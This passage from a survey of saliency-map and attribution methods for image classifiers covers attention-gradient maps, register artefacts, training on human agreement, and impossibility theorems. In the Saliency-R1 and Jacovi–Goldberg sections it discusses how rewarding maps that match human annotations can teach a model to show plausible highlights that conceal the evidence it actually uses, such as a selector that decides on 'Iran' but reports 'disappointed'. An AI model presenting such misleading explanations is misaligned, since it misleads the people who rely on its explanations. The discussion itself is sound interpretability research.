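The slope therefore reflects the value vector, the chosen class and, for small changes, the effect of the MLP that follows. Multiplying the slope by the attention weight gives exactly the contributions in the carpet example, which are 0.07 for the carpet and either 0.6 or −0.4 for the dog, depending on the class.

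Across several layers, the finished map does not add up to the class score. The slope for an attention weight in layer 1 already reflects everything that later layers do to that content, so multiplying by those layers' matrices counts some of it again. Setting negative values to zero within each head also hides cases where two heads cancel each other out. The method is best regarded as a well-motivated heuristic, and its maps need testing like any others.

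### Two refinements from 2026

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, keep the product of attention and gradient but change how they combine it. They give each head a weight equal to its share of the layer's total absolute gradient, so that heads with little influence count for less. They also add the layers' maps instead of multiplying them, because long products can make the values vanish, and they leave out the early layers, which they consider noisy. To decide where to start, they try different layers and keep the one that scores best on a faithfulness test with validation images. (*GMAR* (2025) also weights heads by their gradients, but within rollout.)

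On five image collections, FocusViT had the highest correlation between the scores of patches and the effect of removing them, but the correlations were small, from 0.034 to 0.156, where 1 is perfect. On flower photographs it led only narrowly, with 0.035 compared with 0.032 for relevance propagation and 0.029 for Grad-CAM. FocusViT's formula uses the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, although elsewhere Ali and colleagues refer to class scores. Raising the correct class's score usually lowers the loss, so anyone who implements the formula literally may keep the evidence against the class and discard the evidence for it.

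Šula adds a sparse autoencoder to the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues. This second network rewrites a patch token as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Šula's medical models, it turns a token's 768 numbers into 49,152 features, with at most 128 active. Some features seem to represent recognisable things such as fur or printed text. Šula multiplies each feature's activation by its effect on the class score, sums the products for each patch, and uses the total to strengthen or weaken the attention the patch receives.

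The change improved scores on all three faithfulness measures for each of three datasets, and eight of the nine improvements were statistically significant. On chest X-rays, the correlation measure rose from 0.31 to 0.44. These figures are not comparable with those of Ali and colleagues, who used other data and settings. When Šula shuffled the directions assigned to the features, most of the gain disappeared, and on ImageNet the correlation fell below that of the original method. Šula concludes that the meaning of the features is essential.

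The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. If feature k has activation f_k and direction d_k, and g is now the gradient at the patch token x, the patch's total is

Σ_k f_k (d_k · g) = g · Σ_k f_k d_k ≈ g · x

because the autoencoder's purpose is to make Σ_k f_k d_k reproduce x. Apart from reconstruction error and a bias term, the total is just the token multiplied by its own gradient, which one can compute without an autoencoder. Shuffling the directions replaces x with an unrelated vector, so it would ruin the result under either explanation. A comparison with g · x would show whether the features add anything. They do make errors easier to investigate: Šula found that the method sometimes suppressed a fur feature on a giant panda and a feather feature on a vulture, removing the very texture that identified the animal.

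### A model built to produce its own map

Another approach is to change the model so that no approximation is necessary. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built the Hindered Transformer (HiT), in which patch tokens never exchange information through attention. Only the CLS token collects content from them, and it does not pass through the MLPs. Its final state is therefore a sum of contributions from individual patches, and a linear classifier turns that sum into a class score:

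S = Σ_l Σ_j c_l(j)

Here c_l(j) is what patch j contributes in layer l. Adding up a patch's contributions over the layers gives its value on the map, and the whole map adds up to the score. (The calculation divides the network's constant terms evenly among the patches.)

This design reduces accuracy. The base-sized HiT classifies 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B and 83.6% for DeiT3-B, two standard ViTs of similar size. On a collection of pet photographs, the figures are 88.6% for HiT and 95.1% for DeiT-B. Averaging neighbouring tokens in two-by-two blocks between some layers raises HiT's ImageNet accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0%, but makes the map coarser.

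HiT also offers a rare way to check other attribution methods, because its map is an exact breakdown of the score. Jeanneret and colleagues restored each image piece by piece, starting with the regions each map scored highest, and averaged the probability of the predicted class over the steps. On ImageNet, HiT's maps scored 0.57, while Grad-CAM scored 0.49 and an adapted version of rollout scored 0.40 on the same network. Grad-CAM and rollout therefore missed some of what the network relied on, though the ranking might differ on a standard ViT.

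Even when the patches' contributions add up exactly, removing one patch changes the contributions of the others, because the attention weights depend on all the patches together. Jeanneret and colleagues also acknowledge that the map shows where the evidence came from but not which features the network used there.

### Bright patches on empty background

In many ViTs, a few patches of sky or plain wall receive far more attention than the object. Darcet and colleagues described these artefacts in 2024 and linked them to tokens with unusually large values. They proposed that large networks reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. To remedy this, they added extra tokens, called registers, that are tied to no patch and can store this information instead.

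A single background patch with a high attention weight can hide the object in a heatmap. If that patch has a weight of 0.5 and each patch showing the dog has 0.01, rescaling the map so that its maximum is 1 leaves the dog patches at 0.02, which is almost black.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) repeated the work on more models. They confirmed that in the largest version of DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, the tokens with large values occur mostly where neighbouring patches look alike. But they also found such tokens in several small models. In another version of DINOv2, they found a patch with very high attention whose token did not have large values, so checking for large values will miss some artefacts in attention maps.

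Registers reduce the number of tokens with large values but don't fully remove the artefacts, according to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025). *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to imitate registers in an existing model by editing the neurons that create these values.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that registers don't fully solve the problem. They scored each patch by how similar its final token was to the final CLS token, which is a different quantity from attention. In a standard ViT, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a CNN. Adding registers left the ViT's figure almost unchanged, at 41.5%. When they masked more than half of the image, starting with the highest-scoring patches, accuracy hardly changed and sometimes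 rose slightly. Accuracy dropped sharply when they masked the lowest-scoring patches instead.

Information about the object appears to spread into background tokens during processing. A map that highlights a patch of wall may therefore correctly show that the token at that position resembles the network's summary of the image, even though the wall itself contributed almost nothing. This affects any map that treats a late token as if it still represented its original patch, including Grad-CAM maps from late layers.

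Rollout should in principle handle background tokens better, because it traces their content back to the patches it came from, but it uses attention weights to measure how much content moved. Multiplying attention weights by gradients darkens a background token that receives attention without affecting the score. But if the token stores information about the dog that the classifier uses, its gradient can be large, and the wall stays bright on the map.

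## The case for agreement with people as evidence of sound reasoning

A heatmap that highlights a blank wall may only reflect a quirk of the attribution method, but many researchers would take it as a warning about the model. *AutoSIGHT* (2025), a paper on eye-tracking and expertise, states the view plainly: if an accurate model's maps highlight irrelevant features, the model is more likely to have learned accidental patterns and may struggle with new images. The full argument has four steps:

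1. People know which parts of an image bear on a task, such as the dog when the task is to name its breed.
2. The saliency map marks the parts the model relied on.
3. If the map falls on the parts people would mark, the model is therefore less likely to rely on a shortcut elsewhere in the image.
4. A model without such shortcuts is more likely to be right about new images where the shortcuts would fail.

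The second step is to assume that the map is faithful. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) point out in *VisFIS* that earlier work generally did so, and that without this assumption, a resemblance between model and human maps is not evidence of similar reasoning.

The argument addresses a weakness of ordinary testing. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. Someone who measures only accuracy must first suspect this shortcut and then collect photographs of boats on land to catch it, while someone who looks at saliency maps only needs to notice that the highlighted areas are repeatedly outside the boat.

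### The original Grad-CAM experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people untrained in the field could tell a better network from a worse one by their maps. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, a finer gradient map that picks out details such as a cat's stripes. In a preliminary experiment, 43 online workers looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and named the one each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

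In the main experiment, 54 workers compared maps from two CNNs, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so the workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

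The workers preferred the better network, as they should if the argument is right, but they showed most of that preference without Grad-CAM. Because the experiment compared only two networks, it also can't show whether the workers were responding to reliability or to some other difference between the maps, such as sharpness.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to answer questions about pictures. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would score zero. This modest agreement arose without any training on which regions mattered. As evidence for the faithfulness premise, they reported a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion, which was higher than for the earlier methods they tried but still low.

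The classifier of doctors and nurses in the Grad-CAM paper, the best-known case of a bias found with the method, fits the argument less well than one might expect. Its maps highlighted faces, which would have counted as agreement if annotators had marked the whole person, but as disagreement if they had marked only the uniform and equipment. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the image are relevant to the task before looking at any map.

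### A score for a whole model

A handful of maps is easy to cherry-pick. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, therefore average agreement over a whole dataset:

EA = (1/N) Σ_i A_i

Here N is the number of images and A_i is the agreement on image i. A_i is either the overlap between the map's bright area and the human region, divided by their combined area, or a score of 1 if the map's brightest point lies in the human region and 0 if it doesn't.

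They first tried the score on handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. One network trained on images where the square's colour matched the digit (every 0 had a red square, for example), and the other trained on images with random colours. The last column of the table gives the brightest-point score on images where the colour matched the digit.

| Training images | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Brightest point on the digit |
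|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |

The maps help detect the problem, but accuracy on images with matching colours does not. Suppose we have one of these two networks and don't know which. A single map with its brightest point on the digit favours the sound network by 0.699 to 0.048, or about 15 to 1. A brightest point elsewhere favours the network that uses the shortcut by 0.952 to 0.301, or about 3 to 1. These are ideal conditions for the argument, because the shortcut lies outside the digit and we know which pixels should matter.

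Faces are a harder case. Bang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise smiles, one of them on photographs in which black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. Both were more than 90% accurate on test images with a similar bias, but the biased network's accuracy fell to 66% on balanced images. The brightest point on its maps was never on the mouth, but even the unbiased network's maps were brightest there in only 26% of images.

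Bang and colleagues then trained three more networks on the balanced photographs. All three were 92–93% accurate, but the brightest point in their saliency maps fell on the mouth in 84%, 39% and 0.2% of images. For the third network, it was usually on the nose. Judged only by how often that point fell on the mouth, the third network looks about as suspicious as the biased one, although its training data had no such bias.

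Bang and colleagues recommend comparing each network with several acceptable regions, since people also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes. This avoids false alarms but weakens the test. When facial skin counts as the right region, all three networks score above 99%.

Bang and colleagues also computed the score for 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Some accurate classifiers had low agreement, and some with high agreement were less accurate. A classifier could rely on the part of the picture that shows the apple and still use only its colour. They expected classifiers with higher agreement to adapt better to a new task, but the score did not predict how well the classifiers learned the categories of another image collection, CIFAR-100, from one example per category. They suggest that CIFAR-100's small pictures, which usually contain a single object, may be too simple to reveal a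 benefit. They may be right, but their largest experiment still does not support the fourth step of the argument.

### Agreement as a reward

Bang and colleagues propose training models directly on agreement with people. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Saliency-R1*, using a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their maps add up what each part of the image contributes directly to the scores of the words in the answer, by way of the written reasoning. They accept that other methods may be more faithful, but theirs takes little enough computation to run throughout training.

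The training set has 8,080 questions, each with a box around the region that matters for the answer. The model produces eight responses to a question, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_saliency

R_saliency = Σ_{i in box} M(i) / Σ_{i in image} M(i)

where M(i) is the map's value at pixel i. The first two terms are each 0 or 1, for a correct answer and the required layout. The third is the share of the map's total that lies inside the box.

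Gong and colleagues raised that share from 19% to 30% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM. They present the increase as better interpretability, but they rewarded the model for that share, and agreement is no longer independent evidence of sound reasoning once it is a training target. In an ordinary model, the map is drawn to the box only because the model uses what is there or because the method is flawed. After this training, a high share could mean that the model has learned to use the right evidence, or only that it has learned to produce the right map. The previous section described models that relied heavily on features while giving them little attention, which shows that training can make a model's map differ from the evidence it uses.

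The best reply relies on benchmark accuracy rather than the maps. Adding the saliency reward to the same training raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. All nine improved, although more than half of the total gain came from SalBench, which tests whether the model can find the odd one out among similar items. Without SalBench, the average gain is about 0.8 points. More surprisingly, a version rewarded only for saliency, never for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full version and beat the version without the saliency reward.

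Gong and colleagues also added noise to parts of the images. Noise in the important region reduced their model's accuracy more than the original's, which suggests that their model had come to depend more on that region. They also say that background noise reduced their model's accuracy less than the original's, but their figures do not support this. In a small user study, 12 volunteers rated the new model's maps 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the original's. These ratings measure plausibility, which the training could improve whether or not it improved the model's reasoning.

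### Tuning attention on human gaze

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained ViT-B/16 to attend where people look. The human data came from SALICON, a collection that uses mouse recordings as a substitute for eye-tracking. Knights adjusted only the attention weights' parameters, about a third of the network, and left the MLPs and the classifier as they were. Training minimised the sum of two quantities:

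L = L_distill + L_KL

The first term measures how far the CLS token's final state has moved from its value in the original network. The second measures how far the network's attention rollout map is from the human map.

The tuned network's maps came closer to the human ones on all five measures of similarity. A control network, trained on human maps shuffled between images, improved less. Tuning also shifted the network's attention from slightly favouring large objects to slightly favouring small ones, which human attention also favours. Accuracy did not change detectably on ImageNet, on distorted versions of its images, or on ObjectNet, a collection that varies objects' viewpoints and backgrounds. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by 222 to 1, 243 to 1 and 89 to 1.

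Knights describes this as human-like attention for free. The result is awkward for the argument from agreement, because if closer agreement meant less reliance on shortcuts, one would expect an improvement on ObjectNet in particular, and there was none. This is less surprising given the first term of the loss, which penalised any change to the final CLS token. The classifier reads only that token, so the network could rearrange its attention only in ways that left its answers much the same. Agreement can therefore rise while classification performance stays the same.

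Knights argues that the network did not merely copy the human maps, because its preference for large objects reversed even though it was never explicitly trained on object size. But the human maps already contain the preference for small objects, so a network that copied them well enough would pick it up too.

A better defense of the argument is that people in SALICON explored the pictures freely, so their maps record what catches the eye rather than what identifies an object. The argument's first step is about regions relevant to the task, and Knights did not train on those. Training would also help little if the network had few harmful shortcuts to begin with.

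The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a CNN, with Grad-CAM in place of rollout. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights thinks this is because a CNN has no separate attention weights to adjust.

### Whether human maps make models better

Better performance on unfamiliar images would support this view more strongly than better-looking maps would, and researchers have reported such gains since at least 2019. *Taking a HINT* (2019) trained a visual question-answering model to rank image regions by importance in the same order as people do. Accuracy improved by 5% with human maps for only 1.5% of the data. The test, VQA-CP, changes which answers are common for each type of question, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly.

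Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. The model scored 40.1% on the test without the extra training, 48.2% with human maps, 48.0% with the maps inverted so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and 48.1% with random maps. The extra training seems to have helped by disrupting the model's tendency to guess from the question, whichever regions the maps marked as important. On a dataset where the common answers were the same in training and testing, the human maps lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

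Ying and colleagues took up this challenge. Besides rewarding agreement, they trained their model to answer correctly from the important objects alone, to answer with low confidence from the unimportant ones alone, and to give unimportant objects little weight. On computer-generated scenes with a changed mix of questions, the model scored 43.8%, compared with 39.1% for the best alternative that didn't use human annotations. With random annotations it scored 33.3%, so this time the content of the annotations mattered.

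They also sorted millions of individual answers by how faithful the map was and how well it agreed with the human annotation. When the map was faithful, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed closely with the annotation, and about 12.5% of the time if it hardly agreed at all. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had essentially no relation to accuracy. This is the best evidence for the argument, and it also shows how much the argument depends on the maps being faithful.

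Agreement was much less informative about whole models. Across models, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The model that did best on the changed questions agreed less with people than the untreated one did, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions was enough to predict its accuracy on the changed ones, and adding measures of agreement and faithfulness did not improve the prediction.

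The kind of human map used in training can make a large difference. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN to detect fake or abnormal eyes presented to an iris scanner, then tested it on types it had never encountered. At a setting that wrongly rejects 1% of real eyes, the ordinary network missed an average of 78% of the fake or abnormal ones. Training on cleaned-up records of people's first glances reduced this to 67%. Training on regions that people had marked by hand gave results 1 to 3 points worse than the ordinary network's, even when the marks were blurred to match the spread of the gaze maps. The gain from glances is therefore unlikely to come from the extra training alone. It also varied by type, as misses fell by 36 points for printed irises but rose by 16 for printed irises with patterned contact lenses. If people's glances carry useful information that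 their deliberate marks lack, the argument's first step needs care, because people may not be able to point out what they use.

Work on VLMs has continued in the same direction. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guided attention towards annotated evidence during reinforcement learning, but only for responses that earned a high reward. Average scores on three models rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) instead trained attention to follow the objects a model mentions in its reasoning. This method beat earlier ones across 25 benchmarks, and a check showed that the gains did not come simply from moving attention towards the centre of the image.

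*Faithful-MR1* (2026) comes closest to answering the objection about training targets. It runs the model on both the original image and a masked copy to find the words in the response whose probabilities change most. It then rewards the model for paying more attention to the image at those words than at others, but only if the answer is correct, so a well-placed map alone is not enough. The masking confirms that those words depend on the image, but the reward still uses attention as a stand-in for how the model uses the image.

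## The case for testing maps on the model, and the case against maps as explanations

The masking step in *Faithful-MR1* changes the image and runs the model again to find which words depend on the image. People who hold the second view of saliency maps would check every map this way, for instance by erasing the parts of the image it scores highest. They judge a map by whether the model's output changes as the map predicts, however convincing viewers find it.

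Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, describe a case in which misjudging it would do harm. A judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it has legal consequences. An explanation that made no sense would at least make the judge suspicious.

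Tests on the model also rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs reasons about them similarly, so a map should hardly change when the image and the output hardly change. The third is the linearity assumption that heatmaps need, which is that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another.

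The linearity assumption can fail. Suppose a network adds 4 points to the "boxer" score if it finds at least one ear. Covering either ear alone doesn't change the score, so a test that covers one patch at a time would give both ears a score of zero. If the network instead needs both ears to add the points, covering either one lowers the score by 4, and the two drops add up to 8. The measurements are correct in both cases, but neither pair of numbers divides the 4 points between the ears. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumption, and conclude only that heatmaps can be faithful under certain circumstances.

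This view still allows researchers to consider human agreement once a map has passed its tests, since Ying and colleagues found that agreement was associated with correct answers only when the maps were faithful.

### Plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and reject plausibility even as a goal. Someone who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision. Persuading her that it is right is a different goal, and it works against her when the decision is wrong. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match those of human annotators, and the first view treats much the same measure as evidence of sound reasoning.

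Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a text classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. By the usual standard the highlights are faithful, because the predictor used nothing else. But Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who was disappointed that a film about the history of Iran was so short. In the training data, "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does. The selector has learned from the highlights of human annotators, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It can therefore classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed". The highlight looks sensible, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision.

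They also looked for hidden signals in real systems of this kind. They gave another network only the positions of the highlighted words and had it guess the system's decision. On news stories with four possible topics, it was right 35–42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the systems' predictors used the positions, but nothing in the training prevented it.

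Training that rewards a vision model for maps that match human boxes creates the same incentive. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because it can make a model's error look like a reasonable judgement. They propose that a system should decide from the whole input, then select a highlight, then check that the highlighted part alone leads to the same decision. The highlight then counts as supporting evidence, but it may not contain everything that affected the decision.

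### Where a network looks and what it does there

Rudin would object even to a map that passed every such test. She shows two attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so if one explains why the picture might show a husky, the other explains equally well why it might show a flute. Researchers usually publish maps only for the correct class, which she thinks gives readers false confidence in the method and the model.

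Part of this complaint depends on the method. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" clearly differed in the photograph of a dog and a cat. But the maps for two breeds of dog can be nearly the same, because the evidence for both is on the same animal. The network then chooses between the breeds by how it uses the animal's features, which a score for each location doesn't show.

Rudin accepts that maps can help users see which part of an image a classifier does not use. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can interpret without a separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs testing. Many researchers made that claim about attention weights before others tested it.

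### A theorem about attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result that supports the sceptical view. It concerns methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. Write φ_j for the attribution of feature j, f for the model and x for the input. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

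Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j), it gives each feature j the same attribution as it would if f_j were the whole model.

Two widely used methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are complete and linear, though Integrated Gradients needs a mild smoothness condition. Integrated Gradients adds up a feature's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature goes from a baseline value to its actual value, and averages this change over the possible combinations of the other features.

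With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The table applies this to three small models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
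| k(x) = x² − x + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models f and g both receive an attribution of 1 at x = 1, but f is increasing there and g is decreasing. Lowering x from 1 to 0.75 reduces the output of f to 0.75 and raises the output of g to 1.125. A user who reads the positive attribution as "more of this feature means a higher score" is right about f and wrong about g. The model k receives an attribution of 0, although its output responds to small changes in x around 1 just as f's does.

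The theorem extends this to any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. A user applies some rule that takes the attribution and decides which behaviour the model has. Her sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects one behaviour, and her specificity is the probability that it correctly rules that behaviour out when the model has the other. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

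specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, which reaches this limit. The attribution therefore cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, then change the function further away until the completeness equation gives whatever attribution they want. They produce the same attribution for a model that rises near the input and one that falls, so no rule based on the attribution can tell the two apart. The proof requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to contain the altered functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

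The guarantee covers every model in the class, including awkward pairs like these that training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, and under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten CNNs on each of three collections of small images. For a sample of pixels, they tried to infer from the attribution whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. But so did plain gradients and two other methods, none of which the theorem covers, so completeness and linearity cannot be the whole reason. People also read heatmaps by region, not pixel by pixel. The theorem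 extends to groups of features, but these experiments do not show how well attributions work for regions.

### Where Grad-CAM stands

*GRALIS* (2026), a paper on a rival method, points out that plain Grad-CAM is not complete. The theorem therefore does not apply to it. Grad-CAM has no baseline, and the values in its maps do not generally add up to the class score. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) concludes that such maps are a poor basis for comparing models.

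Methods that the theorem doesn't cover can make similar errors. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes a model built to ignore the left half of an image. Grad-CAM still assigns importance to that half because it averages slopes across cells. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in two cells, one on the left with a slope of 0 and one on the right with a slope of 0.8. The average slope is 0.4, so both cells score 0.4, even though the left one has no effect on the output.

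Gradient methods also have a limitation, which mirrors the one in the theorem. The slope at the input separates f from g in the table but is the same for f and k, even though setting the feature to zero would lower f from 1 to 0 and leave k unchanged. One number per location cannot in general describe both the effect of small changes, which the slope gives, and the change from the baseline, which a complete attribution gives. A complete attribution may therefore get the local slope wrong, and a slope may get the effect of removal wrong.

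In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model might be. They call an explanation informative if combining it with the prediction leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By this standard, the gradient at a single input is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They work with tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work.

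### Correlated features and features that cancel noise

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different impossibility result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are correlated, meaning that they usually occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, and is unrelated to the completeness equation above.

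Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate dog classifiers, one relying more on the left ear and the other more on the right. A faithful ranking of the features must put the left ear first for one network and the right ear first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must rank one ear above the other. No ranking can do all three. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. When they averaged over at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings reversed.

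Their result is about the overall importance of features across retrained models, so it does not rule out a faithful heatmap for one network and one photograph. It also takes the attribution scores as given, since "faithful" means only that the ranking follows them. But it shows that two networks can have different maps without either map being wrong. The three smile classifiers that Bang and colleagues trained on balanced photographs may be an example, since they were about equally accurate but their maps were usually brightest on different parts of the face.

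Even a faithful map of a sound model can highlight something that carries no information about the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such features suppressors. Suppose the brightness of a dog's coat in a photograph depends on both the coat's shade and the lighting, while the brightness of the wall behind it depends only on the lighting. A good breed classifier can subtract the wall's brightness from the coat's, which gives the wall as much weight as the coat even though it is unrelated to the breed. A viewer who saw the wall highlighted would probably take it for a shortcut and reject a network that was handling the lighting correctly. Haufe and colleagues list many methods that give suppressors importance, including gradients, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that faithfulness to the model is not enough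 to diagnose it, because the user also needs to know how the features relate to each other in the data.

### No method for every task

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues from such disagreement that the methods cannot all be formal versions of one intuitive idea of "importance".

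Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a recurring pattern behind this confusion, with saliency maps as the first case. Researchers introduced the early methods with attractive pictures but no guarantee that they would work for any practical task. Later tests cast doubt on several of these methods. In some tests, the maps changed little after the network's weights were randomised. Further work then questioned the tests, because their results depend on the combination of method, network and task. Chaszczewicz concludes that none of these methods explains models reliably for every task.

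A map can still be useful for a defined task. Disagreement between a gradient map and an occlusion map is not a problem if one is used to study small changes to the image and the other to study removing parts of it. A defined task can also limit the possible models, which removes the freedom that the impossibility theorem depends on. In Bang and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares, a single map could be strong evidence because the only question was which of two known networks one had. The same map would be much weaker evidence about a network of unknown origin. A map that is useful for one task also may not be useful for another. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps helped people learn some features a network was sensitive to but barely helped them predict its output.

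Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, one can vary the watermark and record the output. They derive how many runs this takes, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a single pixel needs only five.

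These figures allow for the worst case, in which the model reacts only to a rare combination of pixel values. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can often test for it by covering the relevant part of the image in a few hundred images. A map can suggest which shortcut to test for, and to be useful for this it only has to be right more often than a blind search.

### Where the three views part

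The three views give different answers to four questions, all of which evidence can help to settle.

1. Does the map track the model? The argument from human agreement assumes that it does. The second view wants this shown for each method and kind of network, by altering the model or the image and checking the map against the result. Rudin expects any explanation to be wrong some of the time, and would not be satisfied by a map that passed.

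2. What does agreement with people measure? It may reflect sound reasoning, or only the plausibility of the map. It may also depend on matters unrelated to either, such as the choice of layer or the way annotators drew their boxes. If agreement is evidence of sound reasoning, models with higher agreement should do better on images where shortcuts fail.

3. Does the right region mean the right evidence? Those who rely on agreement need most harmful shortcuts to lie outside the region that people would mark. For the sceptics, a shortcut inside that region is the typical danger, and no score for a location can reveal it. Changing one feature of the object while leaving the others alone would show which features the network uses.

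4. Does the map help a person predict the model? *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two links here: the explanation has to reflect the model, and its accuracy has to improve the user's understanding. Tests on the model examine only the first link. A map could pass them all and still leave its viewer no better at guessing what the network will do with the next photograph.

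## Whether the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, scrambling the network should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular attribution methods failed both. Other researchers have built networks that provably ignore part of the image to see whether maps highlight that part anyway. Others have covered the highlighted pixels and recorded the effect on the output.

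### Scrambling weights and labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started at the layer that produces the class scores and worked backwards until they had replaced all the weights, recomputing the maps at each stage. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing.

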